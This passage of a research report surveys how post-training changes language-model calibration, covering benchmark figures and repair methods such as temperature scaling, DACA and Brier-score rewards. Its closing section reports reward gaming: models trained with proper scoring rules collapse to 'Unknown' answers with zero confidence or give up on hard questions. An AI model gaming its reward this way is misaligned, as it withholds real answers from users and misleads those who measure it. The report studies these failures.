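The score is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the other 19 then have tiny probabilities. If 20 tokens each have a probability of 5 percent, *c* is 3.0. If one has 99 percent and the other 19 share the rest equally, *c* is 7.2. Because *c* isn't a probability, it can't be compared with the share of right answers to calculate an ECE. The study tests only whether higher confidence goes with right answers.

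Before the chain of thought, the researchers measured *c* at the first token of the reply and checked whether it was higher on problems the model went on to solve. After the chain of thought, they averaged *c* over each complete solution. They drew 256 solutions per problem and compared a majority vote among all of them with a vote among the most confident 10 percent. If confidence is informative, the second vote should be more accurate.

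| Model | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions vote | Accuracy, most confident 10% vote | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% | +0.2 |
| After SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% | −5.4 |
| After RL | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% | +5.4 |
| After on-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% | −5.0 |

Before reasoning, the RL model's confidence tended to be higher on problems that it would fail. After reasoning, however, it was the only confidence score that clearly improved the vote. On-policy distillation gave the best signal before reasoning but a misleading one afterwards. SFT made confidence less informative at both points, although the SFT model's confidence during the chain of thought was useful for abandoning bad attempts early.

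The averages give two 30-problem AIME tests the same weight as the 500-problem MATH500. More than half of the RL model's 5.4-point gain comes from AIME 2025. But the three trained models' results on MATH500 go in the same directions as the averages. On that test, the RL model's AUROC before reasoning was 0.255, and the accuracy of its vote rose from 83.2 to 86.7 percent.

Li and colleagues explain the reversal by tracking the model's confidence as each solution progresses. In the RL model, confidence is similar for right and wrong attempts at first and diverges once the model has committed to an approach. After on-policy distillation, the model gradually becomes more confident in wrong attempts than in right ones.

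The two tests also measure different abilities. The first compares different problems, as a calibration plot does, while the vote compares attempts at the same problem. The RL model could be good at picking its best attempt and still be unable to identify which problems are too hard for it. This may be why the results look so different from those of Xie and colleagues' comparison on Qwen3-4B, in which SFT gave the best ranking across questions.

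Neither test closely matches the GPT-4 plots. The opening token of a reply isn't an answer, so confidence in it may reflect habitual phrasing more than a judgment about the problem. All three copies also started from an instruct model, so the study doesn't measure the effect of the earlier post-training. It does show that the effect of RL on confidence can change sign depending on when it's measured.

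### Whose answer is it?

A model's confidence can also depend on who appears to have given the answer. In June 2026, Mario Sanz-Guerrero and two colleagues tested this on small and large instruct models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*.

The test presented each of an MMLU question's four options in turn as the answer. The option appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had chosen it, or in the user's message along with the question. The model then rated its confidence in that option by one of three methods: the probability it assigned to "true" when asked whether the answer was correct, a written percentage, or one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high".

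| Method | Extra confidence in "own" answer, in points | Increase in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 | 0.098 |
| Written percentage | 18.1 | 0.179 |
| Phrase | 26.8 | 0.261 |

With all three methods, the models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own. Llama 3.1 70B showed almost no effect when it wrote a percentage or a phrase, with differences of under 3 points. The effect also appeared on arithmetic problems, on TruthfulQA and MMLU questions without options, and in a smaller test of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with their users, should have had the opposite effect and made the models more confident in the user's answer.

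The design is good because it keeps the answer fixed. If each model had chosen its own answers, they would have been right more often, and higher confidence in them would have been reasonable. Here three quarters of the "own" answers were wrong, and the model had chosen none of them freely. However, the assistant version of the prompt asked about "your answer" and the user version about "the answer", so a little of the difference could come from that wording.

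Presenting an answer as the user's rather than the model's own lowers ECE, but not necessarily because the model judges better. Exactly one of the four options is right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100 percent. The average totals ranged from about 198 to 315 percent for answers presented as the model's own and from 135 to 243 percent for those presented as the user's. With totals so far above 100, any general reduction in confidence would help. When models wrote their confidence as a percentage, ECE fell by almost exactly as much as confidence did, which suggests that most of the ratings simply moved down.

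#### What this means for tests in a chat format

The bias can't have affected the GPT-4 plots directly, because OpenAI didn't ask GPT-4 to rate an answer it had already given. But it can affect experiments in which researchers ask a chat model how sure it is of its previous reply. A base model has no separate turns, so comparing it with a chat model in this way mixes the effect of training with the effect of whether the answer appears to be the model's own.

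With phrases, post-training can appear to make calibration much worse or noticeably better, depending only on whether the answer is in the assistant's turn or the user's. The base models had an average ECE of 0.340, while the instruct models had 0.501 with the answer in the assistant's turn and 0.240 with it in the user's. With the probability of "true", the instruct models were worse than the base models either way (0.288 and 0.190, against 0.096).

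The letter-probability test in the same study avoids this problem and is one of the closest published matches to OpenAI's test. Lower accuracy doesn't explain the instruct models' higher ECEs, because they were more accurate than their base models in all six pairs. The template had a small effect on average, but its effect varied widely between models. For Llama 3.1 8B, ECE rose from 0.066 in the base model to 0.118 after post-training and 0.167 with the template added, so the template accounted for about half of the increase. For Qwen3-4B, the corresponding ECEs were 0.043, 0.240 and 0.242, so the template accounted for almost none of it.

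These ECEs are puzzling in the same way as the 0.074 on OpenAI's right-hand plot. The researchers describe counting all four options, but Gemma 3 4B had an accuracy of 57 percent and an ECE of 0.384 without the template. If the model's only fault was overconfidence in its first choice, its ECE over all options couldn't exceed about 0.215. The reported figures make more sense if they count only the top choice. That doesn't settle what OpenAI did, but it shows how easily a description can differ from the actual calculation.

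### Direction of change in the four studies

| Study | Model | Stage or condition | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B to Tülu 3 | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Confident errors | More at every stage |
| Huang and colleagues | Mistral 7B to Zephyr | SFT | Confident errors | Fewer, because answers were longer |
| Huang and colleagues | Mistral 7B to Zephyr | DPO | Confident errors | Many more, but length confounds the score |
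| Yao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B to DeepMath-Zero | RL only | ECE | Worse, with a large loss of accuracy |
| Yao and colleagues | Two 14B Qwen models | SFT only | ECE | Worse |
| Yao and colleagues | GLM-4-32B to GLM-4-Z1-32B | SFT, then RL | ECE | Better, in line with accuracy |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | SFT | Ranking before / after reasoning | Worse / worse |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL | Ranking before / after reasoning | Much worse / better |
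| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | On-policy distillation | Ranking before / after reasoning | Better / worse |
| *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* | Six instruct models | Answer shown as the model's own, not the user's | Confidence and ECE | Both higher |

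## What is known about later commercial models

OpenAI and its competitors have released many models since GPT-4, but papers from 2026 still cite its March 2023 plots when they need a commercial developer's comparison of calibration before and after post-training. This suggests that no later comparison is widely known, although researchers could have overlooked one in a technical report or system card. The best-known public calibration figures for later models come from two sets of hard questions, SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam, and cover only finished models.

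### Why outsiders can't make the comparison

Repeating OpenAI's test requires access to a base model and the probabilities of the answer letters. Leading commercial developers mostly sell access only to post-trained models. Many also withhold token probabilities, so *Just Ask for Calibration* had to estimate confidence from repeated samples.

With reasoning models, even full access to the probabilities wouldn't be enough to measure calibration, because the probability of the final answer letter mostly reflects the reasoning the model has written. The alternative is to sample the whole solution many times. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) ruled this out for hard reasoning tests because it would take about 100 times as much computing. For an exam of 2,500 questions, that means 250,000 long solutions per model. Researchers have done smaller versions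 of this with open reasoning models, whose base versions are public.

Most tests of commercial models therefore ask the model to state its confidence, which the GPT-4 plots didn't measure at all.

### SimpleQA

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions with a single answer each, such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. A second person then had to reach the same answer independently. The researchers estimate that about 3 percent of the questions are still faulty.

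In the first calibration test, GPT-4o, o1-preview and their smaller "mini" versions gave a best guess and stated their confidence in it as a percentage. Higher percentages went with higher accuracy, but all four models consistently overstated their confidence. *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) used the same method on questions in Chinese, and every model tested was overconfident when its stated confidence was above 50 percent. GPT-4's stated confidence had been close to calibrated on ordinary trivia, so the difficulty of the questions probably explains part of the overconfidence.

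The second test measured semantic confidence. Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times at temperature 1 and compared the frequency of the most common answer with how often that answer was right. On this measure o1-preview, a commercial reasoning model, was roughly calibrated even after post-training, although its stated confidence was too high.

There is some doubt about how well calibrated o1-preview is. The researchers grouped answers by matching their text, which might separate "October 23, 2018" from "23 October 2018", and about a third of SimpleQA's answers are dates. Splitting equivalent answers lowers the measured confidence and can make an overconfident model look calibrated. The paper also has no results for base models, although OpenAI was one of the few organisations that could have produced them, so we can't tell whether post-training improved o1-preview's calibration,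 damaged it slightly or left it unchanged.

SimpleQA also reports how often each model declines to answer, which varies widely between models. The last column below, which is not from the paper, shows the number of right answers minus the number of wrong answers per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with a one-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | −5.4 |
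| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | −7.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 75.3 | −14.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6 | 90.5 | 0.9 | −81.9 |
| o1-mini | 8.1 | 63.4 | 28.5 | −55.3 |

Claude 3 Haiku got far fewer questions right than GPT-4o but would beat it under this rule, because it declined three quarters of the questions. GPT-4o mini and o1-mini got almost the same number right, yet one hardly ever declined and the other did so more than a quarter of the time. All these models had been through post-training, so "post-training" is too broad a category to predict whether a model will admit that it doesn't know. (Every score in the column is negative, so all six would have done better by declining everything.)

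### Humanity's Last Exam

The largest public collection of calibration figures for commercial models comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions, about a quarter of them multiple-choice. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it from questions submitted by nearly 1,000 subject experts. Contributors first tried each question on several leading models, and it went on to human review only if the models failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, did worse on average than random guessing (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025).

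Each model explains its answer, gives the answer and states a confidence from 0 to 100 percent. The exam's calibration error is a root-mean-square (RMS) error, which squares the gap in each bin before averaging:

$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the RMS error is never lower than the ECE for the same bins. In this report's first ECE example, where 60 answers are overconfident by 0.1 and 40 are calibrated, the ECE is 0.06 and the RMS error is about 0.077.

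Accuracy on the exam was very low at first, and calibration errors were above 70 for every model. The figures have improved a good deal since. The May 2026 figures below come from Scale via the table in Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* article, and the November figures come directly from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard.

| Model | Date of figures | Accuracy | Calibration error | Sum of the two |
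|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Early 2025 | 2.7% | 89 | 92 |
| o1 | Early 2025 | 8.0% | 83 | 91 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 20.3% | 34 | 54 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | May 2026 | 24.4% | 67 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | May 2026 | 36.2% | 47 | 83 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | May 2026 | 40.6% | 50 | 91 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | May 2026 | 44.3% | 38 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | May 2026 | 46.4% | 51 | 97 |
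| Second place on the leaderboard | November 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | 67 |
| First place on the leaderboard | November 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | 94 |

The last column is a rough estimate of each model's average stated confidence. If a model is overconfident by about the same amount throughout, adding its accuracy to its error recovers its confidence. Han and colleagues published the actual averages for four OpenAI models, and the sum comes within 3 points of each. For o1 it gives 91 percent when the real figure was 93. (The sums are slightly too low for all four, which shouldn't happen with an RMS error over every answer. Perhaps the calculation leaves a few answers out.)

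On this estimate, GPT-4o was about 92 percent confident in early 2025, and the first-place model in November 2026 was about 94 percent confident. The first-place model's calibration error is 50 points lower than GPT-4o's because its accuracy is 52 points higher. Those two rows give no evidence that developers have taught models to recognise when a question is too hard. The second-place model looks different, with an estimated confidence of about 67 percent and by far the lowest calibration error in the table.

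Calibration figures are also missing for some recent models. Scale Labs reports an accuracy of 46.1 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.5 but does not report its calibration error. Claude Fable 5.2 has scored 80.2 percent on HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions released in September 2026. At that accuracy, a model's average confidence can be at most about 20 points too high, even if it is certain of every answer.

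#### Lower confidence or better judgment?

A low calibration error on the leaderboard doesn't show whether a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. Han and colleagues tested this after o3 scored a much lower error than earlier models. They replaced each model's stated confidence with a random number between 0 and 100 and recalculated the error. o3's error rose only slightly, from 34 to 36, while the other models' errors fell sharply, with o1's dropping from 83 to 45. o3's confidence also had little visible relation to its accuracy from bin to bin. It had simply spread its confidence over the whole scale, which lowers the error on an exam where most answers are wrong.

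They then gave the same models GSM8K, the school word problems that these models almost always solve.

| Model | Confidence, Humanity's Last Exam | Error | Confidence, GSM8K | Accuracy, GSM8K | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 93% | 83 | 100% | 96.4% | 4 |
| o3-mini | 96% | 80 | 100% | 96.2% | 4 |
| o4-mini | 77% | 57 | 99% | 96.9% | 3 |
| o3 | 55% | 34 | 84% | 96.7% | 24 |

o3 was the best calibrated of the four models on the harder test but the worst on the easy problems, where it was underconfident. Also asking it to explain its confidence cut its calibration error there from 24 to 9, although it gave no explanation. The models' stated confidence did vary somewhat with difficulty. All four stated lower confidence on the harder test, but o1's confidence fell by only 7 points while its accuracy fell by 88.

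### Why the exam can't show that post-training is to blame

o1's calibration error was 83 on one test and 4 on the other, with the same weights and the same post-training, so someone who saw only one result could draw the opposite conclusion about post-training from someone who saw only the other. Neither result measures the effect of post-training, because nobody outside OpenAI can give the same questions to o1's base model. If the base model's error on the first test were 80, post-training would have raised it by only 3 points, but if it were 10, the increase would be 73 points.

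Selecting questions that models fail also makes a model overconfident on those questions, even without further training. Suppose a base model is perfectly calibrated on 10,000 questions. It is 90 percent confident on half of them and gets 4,500 right, and it is 50 percent confident on the other half and gets 2,500 right. An exam writer keeps only the 3,000 questions it got wrong. On that exam, the model has an accuracy of zero, an average confidence of 57 percent and an RMS calibration error of 59 percentage points.

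Selection probably isn't the whole explanation for the early figures, though. If *c* is a calibrated model's confidence on each question, its average confidence on the questions it fails is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[c(1-c)]}{\mathbb{E}[1-c]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[c]$$

so it can't be higher than the model's accuracy on the original pool. (In the example, those figures are 57 and 70 percent.) Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 produced questions that beat the models. If we treat each attempt as a separate question, a calibrated model that failed those 13,000 could have been right on at most about 81 percent of the pool. GPT-4o's estimated confidence of 92 percent is above that limit. This is only a rough calculation, since contributors may have tried several versions of one question and reviewers later cut the set to 2,500, but it does suggest that GPT-4o's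 stated confidence was too high even before selection. It says nothing about which stage of training made it so.

The selection effect should be weaker for models released after the exam, because contributors didn't test their questions on them. But it won't disappear if new models tend to make the same mistakes as old ones.

Selecting questions that models fail also lets in faulty ones, because a correct answer is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the whole exam carried out at Alibaba, passed 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 unresolved. Accuracy rose by an average of 7 to 10 points across eight leading models, and by 30 to 40 points on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. Gemini 3 Pro's calibration error fell from 56 to 49 on the full exam and from 74 to 45 on the corrected questions.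 Some of the apparent overconfidence therefore came from correct answers that the exam had marked wrong.

Phan and colleagues treat the high errors as a sign of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues object that calibration error isn't a proper measure of hallucination. A model that invented every answer and stated 0 percent confidence each time would have a calibration error of zero. Still, Phan and colleagues have a point, because someone who asks a model a question at the edge of a specialist field would like it to state low confidence when it is guessing, whatever made it overconfident.

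### A confidence signal lost in an upgrade

The closest thing to a before-and-after report from a user of commercial models is an anecdote in *Alignment is not free*, the 2025 post whose author connected his experience with the GPT-4 plots. The post describes a content-moderation company that had found a usable confidence signal in GPT-4o but lost it when it moved to GPT-4.1 mini.

In the Hacker News thread on *Alignment is not free*, a commenter asked how the author had identified alignment as the cause, since earlier OpenAI models had also been instruction-tuned and the post itself mentioned distillation as another possibility. In the same thread, the author called the connection with GPT-4 "a matter of speculation" and said he was curious whether anyone could reproduce the effect and how much distillation contributed to it.

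The commenter's objection is strong. GPT-4o still had a useful signal after post-training, and the signal was lost between that finished product and the next. The newer model was also a "mini" version, so a difference in size or in how OpenAI trained it could explain the loss as well as alignment could.

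## Whether the lost calibration can be recovered

Attempts to repair a post-trained model's calibration also provide evidence about how post-training changed the model. If post-training only made the model's probabilities more extreme, applying the same correction to every answer should restore them. If it erased the difference in probability between answers likely to be right and answers likely to be wrong, no correction to the final probabilities can recover that difference.

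### A temperature of 2.5

Kadavath and colleagues reported the first repair in 2022, before the GPT-4 plot was published. They tested Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, and the largest were well calibrated even on a hard set of logic puzzles and on TruthfulQA. In a quick side experiment, they also tested models that Anthropic had trained from these with RLHF. Those looked badly miscalibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations.

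Dividing every logit by a temperature *T* is the same as raising every probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a model gives two options probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03, or odds of 32.3 to 1. A temperature of 2.5 raises the odds to the power 0.4, which gives 4.0 to 1, so the probabilities return to about 0.80 and 0.20. The result also depends on the number of options. If three wrong options share the 0.03 equally, the same temperature lowers the first choice to 0.68.

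Researchers usually choose *T* by finding the value that gives the lowest log loss on a set of questions with known answers. If the model in the two-option example is right 80 percent of the time, its average log loss falls from 0.73 at the original temperature to 0.50 at *T* = 2.5, then rises again at higher values.

Since the same temperature worked on all three of Anthropic's evaluations, RLHF had probably changed the probabilities in much the same way on each of them. The sharpening account, in which a reward acts like a lower temperature, predicts this. Kadavath and colleagues cite a similar result from earlier Anthropic work on gender bias, where RLHF models scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature.

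A low ECE after temperature scaling doesn't prove that the model's confidence still distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. If a model gave 0.97 to every answer and was right on 80 percent of them, a temperature of 2.5 would reduce its ECE to zero, but its confidence would still be the same for every answer. The Anthropic result is more convincing because it includes whole calibration curves, and a curve can follow the diagonal over a wide range only if the model is right more often when it is more confident.

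Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not correct. A year later, *Just Ask for Calibration* provided some support for this. It found that the chat version of Llama-2-70B generally remained worse calibrated than the base model even after temperature scaling.

### Using a base model as the guide

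Temperature scaling needs questions with known answers, which are expensive to collect in fields such as medicine. If base models are well calibrated, their probabilities could be used instead of known answers. He et al. (2023) proposed a correction of this kind, and *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang et al., 2025) develops it into a method called Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA).

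If a chat model is more accurate than its base model, choosing the temperature that brings its probabilities closest to the base model's on the same unlabelled questions makes it underconfident. A calibrated base model's average confidence matches its own accuracy. If the base model is right on 60 percent of questions and the chat model on 70 percent, copying the base model's confidence leaves the chat model's confidence 10 points too low.

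Questions on which the two models disagree distort the fitted temperature the most. Suppose the base model gives B a probability of 0.7 on a two-option question and the chat model prefers A. Temperature scaling can't reverse the order of the options, so it can't lower A's probability below 0.5, and the closest match is an infinite temperature. DACA therefore fits the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same answer.

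The table gives average ECEs over the 57 subjects of MMLU. The last column is ordinary temperature scaling, fitted with correct answers.

| Post-trained model | Before | DACA | Temperature scaling with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |

DACA did about as well as the method that used labelled questions, but that method had only a small set of them for each subject. Much of the remaining error could be sampling noise, since some subjects have only about a hundred questions.

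Luo and colleagues also tried DACA on GPT-4o, using other developers' base models because OpenAI hasn't released GPT-4o's own. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from medical entrance exams, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.212 to 0.070 with Gemma-3-12B as the guide and to about 0.08 with Llama-3-8B or Qwen2.5-7B. These small models were used only to estimate how much to soften GPT-4o's probabilities, so whatever made the softened probabilities useful was still in GPT-4o after post-training.

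Luo and colleagues also used this method to compare training stages. They tested three versions of Llama 3.1 8B on MedMCQA, apparently the Tülu 3 checkpoints.

| Stage | ECE before | ECE after DACA |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.149 | 0.046 |
| SFT and DPO | 0.251 | 0.054 |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 0.252 | 0.060 |

DPO added about 10 points to the error, and RLVR added almost nothing. Rescaling with a single temperature removed most of the error at every stage, so DPO seems mainly to have exaggerated the probabilities. The remaining error grew from stage to stage, which is consistent with later training doing some damage that temperature scaling can't fix, but the total increase was only 1.4 points.

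Luo and colleagues report that, after DACA, the answers above any given confidence threshold were more accurate, which should also help users who rely on such thresholds. Temperature scaling mostly achieves this by reducing the number of answers that pass the threshold. It barely changes which answers rank highest, so a user could get much the same result by setting a stricter threshold on the original probabilities.

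#### Keeping some of the disagreements

DACA discards the many questions on which a chat model and its base model disagree. In *SupportCal*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that the typical chat model they tested disagreed with its base model on 29 percent of MedMCQA questions and 47 percent of questions in MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems. Putting these questions back improved calibration until about half were included, and then made it worse.

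*SupportCal* weights each disagreement using two ratios. The first is the base model's probability for the chat model's answer divided by its probability for its own top answer. If those probabilities are 0.36 and 0.40, the ratio is 0.9 and the question counts for a lot, but if they are 0.03 and 0.90, it counts for very little. The second is the average of the same ratio across other base models of similar size. On MedMCQA, average ECE was 0.067 with DACA and 0.051 with *SupportCal*. On MathQA, it was 0.078 with DACA and 0.057 with *SupportCal*. About a third of the MedMCQA gain came from one of the twelve models, Gemma 3 4B, whose ECE started at 0.504 and fell to 0.092 with DACA and 0.029 with *SupportCal*.

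*SupportCal* also makes the theory behind DACA more precise. Luo, Wang and colleagues state that the best temperature for a question is infinite whenever the base model gives the chat model's choice less than an even share of the probability. That is true with two options but not always with four. The best temperature is infinite exactly when the average of the chat model's logits, weighted by the base model's probabilities, is no higher than their plain average. If the chat model's logits are 3, 2.9, 0 and 0 and the base model's probabilities are 0.20, 0.78, 0.01 and 0.01, the weighted average is 2.86 and the plain average is 1.48, so the best temperature is finite even though the base model gives the chat model's choice only 20 percent. Some disagreements are therefore harmless, which helps explain why discarding all of them is wasteful.

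### More fine-tuning

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* describes a repair that uses more post-training. The researchers fine-tuned four overconfident chat models to give the correct letter on 3,000 questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and a set of science questions. They used the ordinary log loss of SFT, and tested the models on 2,000 other questions from the same three sources.

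| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after fine-tuning | ECE before | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tülu | 62.3% | 64.1% | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| Vicuna 7B | 43.4% | 44.8% | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 62.1% | 66.1% | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.3% | 65.1% | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |

Temperature scaling removed between 42 and 60 percent of the error, and fine-tuning removed more in every case. The error left after temperature scaling could be the kind of damage that Kadavath and colleagues warned about. It could also remain because the questions came from three sources, which may each need a different temperature. DACA had reduced the error of what seems to be the same Tülu model to 0.054 on MedMCQA alone, also with a single temperature.

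Fine-tuning transferred better than temperature scaling for only some models. On ARC-Challenge, a science test that wasn't in the training data, fine-tuning gave much lower ECEs for OLMo 2 (0.023 against 0.116) and Mistral (0.042 against 0.099). The two methods tied for Tülu, and temperature scaling did slightly better for Vicuna.

The result seems to conflict with He and colleagues' experiment, in which training on answer letters made a base model overconfident. The difference is probably in the training questions. He and colleagues used an easy task unrelated to the test, whereas these models trained on exam questions that they often got wrong, and log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. The paper lists Vicuna as an RLHF model, but Vicuna's developers used only SFT, so one round of SFT apparently restored calibration that an earlier round had degraded.

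The fine-tuned models kept what they had gained from preference training. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, their replies beat the original models' replies between 46 and 62 percent of the time. However, the method may be less widely needed than these results suggest, because the researchers deliberately picked models with poor calibration. They mention that Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B was decently calibrated in their tests.

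A second version of the method, which also trains on the text of the questions, raised Tülu's accuracy to 83.4 percent, but with an ECE of 0.090. The researchers explain this by proposing an accuracy threshold below which a model can be perfectly calibrated and above which some error is unavoidable. This can't be a mathematical limit on ECE, because a model that is right 83 percent of the time could give every answer a confidence of 0.83 and have an ECE of zero. At most, it is a limit on what fine-tuning can teach a particular network. The 21-point gain in accuracy is also doubtful, since accuracy on ARC-Challenge was no higher than with the first version.

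### Rewarding honest confidence

The repairs so far adjust the probabilities of answer letters. Another group of methods trains a model to state its confidence in words or numbers and includes that statement in the reward. Damani and colleagues had a model reason, answer, discuss what it was unsure about and then write a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

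$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The first term is the usual right-or-wrong reward, and the second is the Brier score with a minus sign. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

and its derivative with respect to *q* is

$$2p(1-q) - 2(1-p)q = 2(p - q)$$

The derivative is positive when *q* is below *p* and negative when *q* is above *p*, so the average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the real chance of being right. If an answer has a 70 percent chance of being right, the average reward is 0.49 when the model states 0.7, 0.45 when it states 0.5, and 0.40 when it claims certainty.

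When the model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. It gains nothing by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, because that earns 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. In two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs the model needed, so that it would sometimes have reason to be unsure. They used GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. Bereket and Leskovec later found that this division causes overconfidence. The new tasks in the table are six tests of trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

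| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, new tasks | ECE, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Adding the Brier score barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated calibration error on the training task. On new tasks, calibration error was half the base model's but still large, at 0.21. When the model gave different answers to the same question in these new tasks, its confidences in those answers often added up to more than 1.

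The calibration that this training produced was mostly new. On HotpotQA, the base model's stated confidence averaged about 93 percent while its accuracy was 40 percent, so there was little good calibration for reinforcement learning to spoil or restore. Ordinary RL lowered the ECE on HotpotQA because it raised accuracy by 23 points, and it made calibration worse only on the new tasks.

The reward mattered much more than the instruction to think about uncertainty. Giving the same instruction to the model with the right-or-wrong reward only lowered its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the discussion of uncertainty from the model trained with the Brier score raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09.

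In a second experiment, on mathematics, training with the Brier score gave an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for the right-or-wrong reward, again at almost the same accuracy. A short round of SFT beforehand improved calibration further in mathematics and on other subjects, but accuracy on the other subjects fell to 43.8 percent, below the base model's 47.8 percent.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derived a reward algebraically identical to the formula above. They started from Kalai and colleagues' proposal to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. They first put the threshold *t* in the prompt and varied it at random during training, but the model's refusals hardly depended on it. They then had the model state its confidence, rescaled the points to a fixed range and averaged the reward over all thresholds.

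After training on mathematics only, Qwen3-4B-Instruct had about the same calibration error on SimpleQA's factual questions as the much larger Grok-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro. This is good evidence that calibration learned in one subject carries over to another. Matching the larger models is less impressive, because a small model that gets most of SimpleQA wrong can achieve a low error just by stating low confidence.

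Wu and colleagues also tried taking confidence estimates from the second network that PPO trains to predict the reward. When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the network's prediction estimates the chance that the answer is right, and training it to minimise squared error encourages calibration. These estimates were a strong baseline, so ordinary PPO can produce a usable confidence estimate as a by-product, even if the model's stated confidence is poor.

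### Rewards that a model can game

*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score. The model answers first and then states its confidence *q*. Its reward is log *q* if the answer was right and log(1 − *q*) if it was wrong. For an answer with a 70 percent chance of being right, the average reward is −0.61 if the model states 0.7 and −1.07 if it states 0.97. Because the reward applies to confidence in an answer already given, it trains the model to judge its answers, not to improve them.

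Such a reward can encourage wrong answers if the model chooses both the answer and the confidence. The best possible score is then zero, and the easiest way to get it is to give an answer that is certainly wrong and state zero confidence in it. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this by training Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct with a range of rewards on two sets of mathematics problems and two versions of HotpotQA.

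With only a logarithmic or Brier reward, accuracy fell to almost zero on all four. Some of the models learned to reply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Adding a point for a right answer solved the problem if the Brier term had a weight of 1, but not always if the weight was 2. An honest model then expects

$$p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p - 1)$$

which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. The model does better by giving up on hard questions. The table shows accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing, where the easy questions still have the relevant ones.

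| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| With Brier score, weight 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
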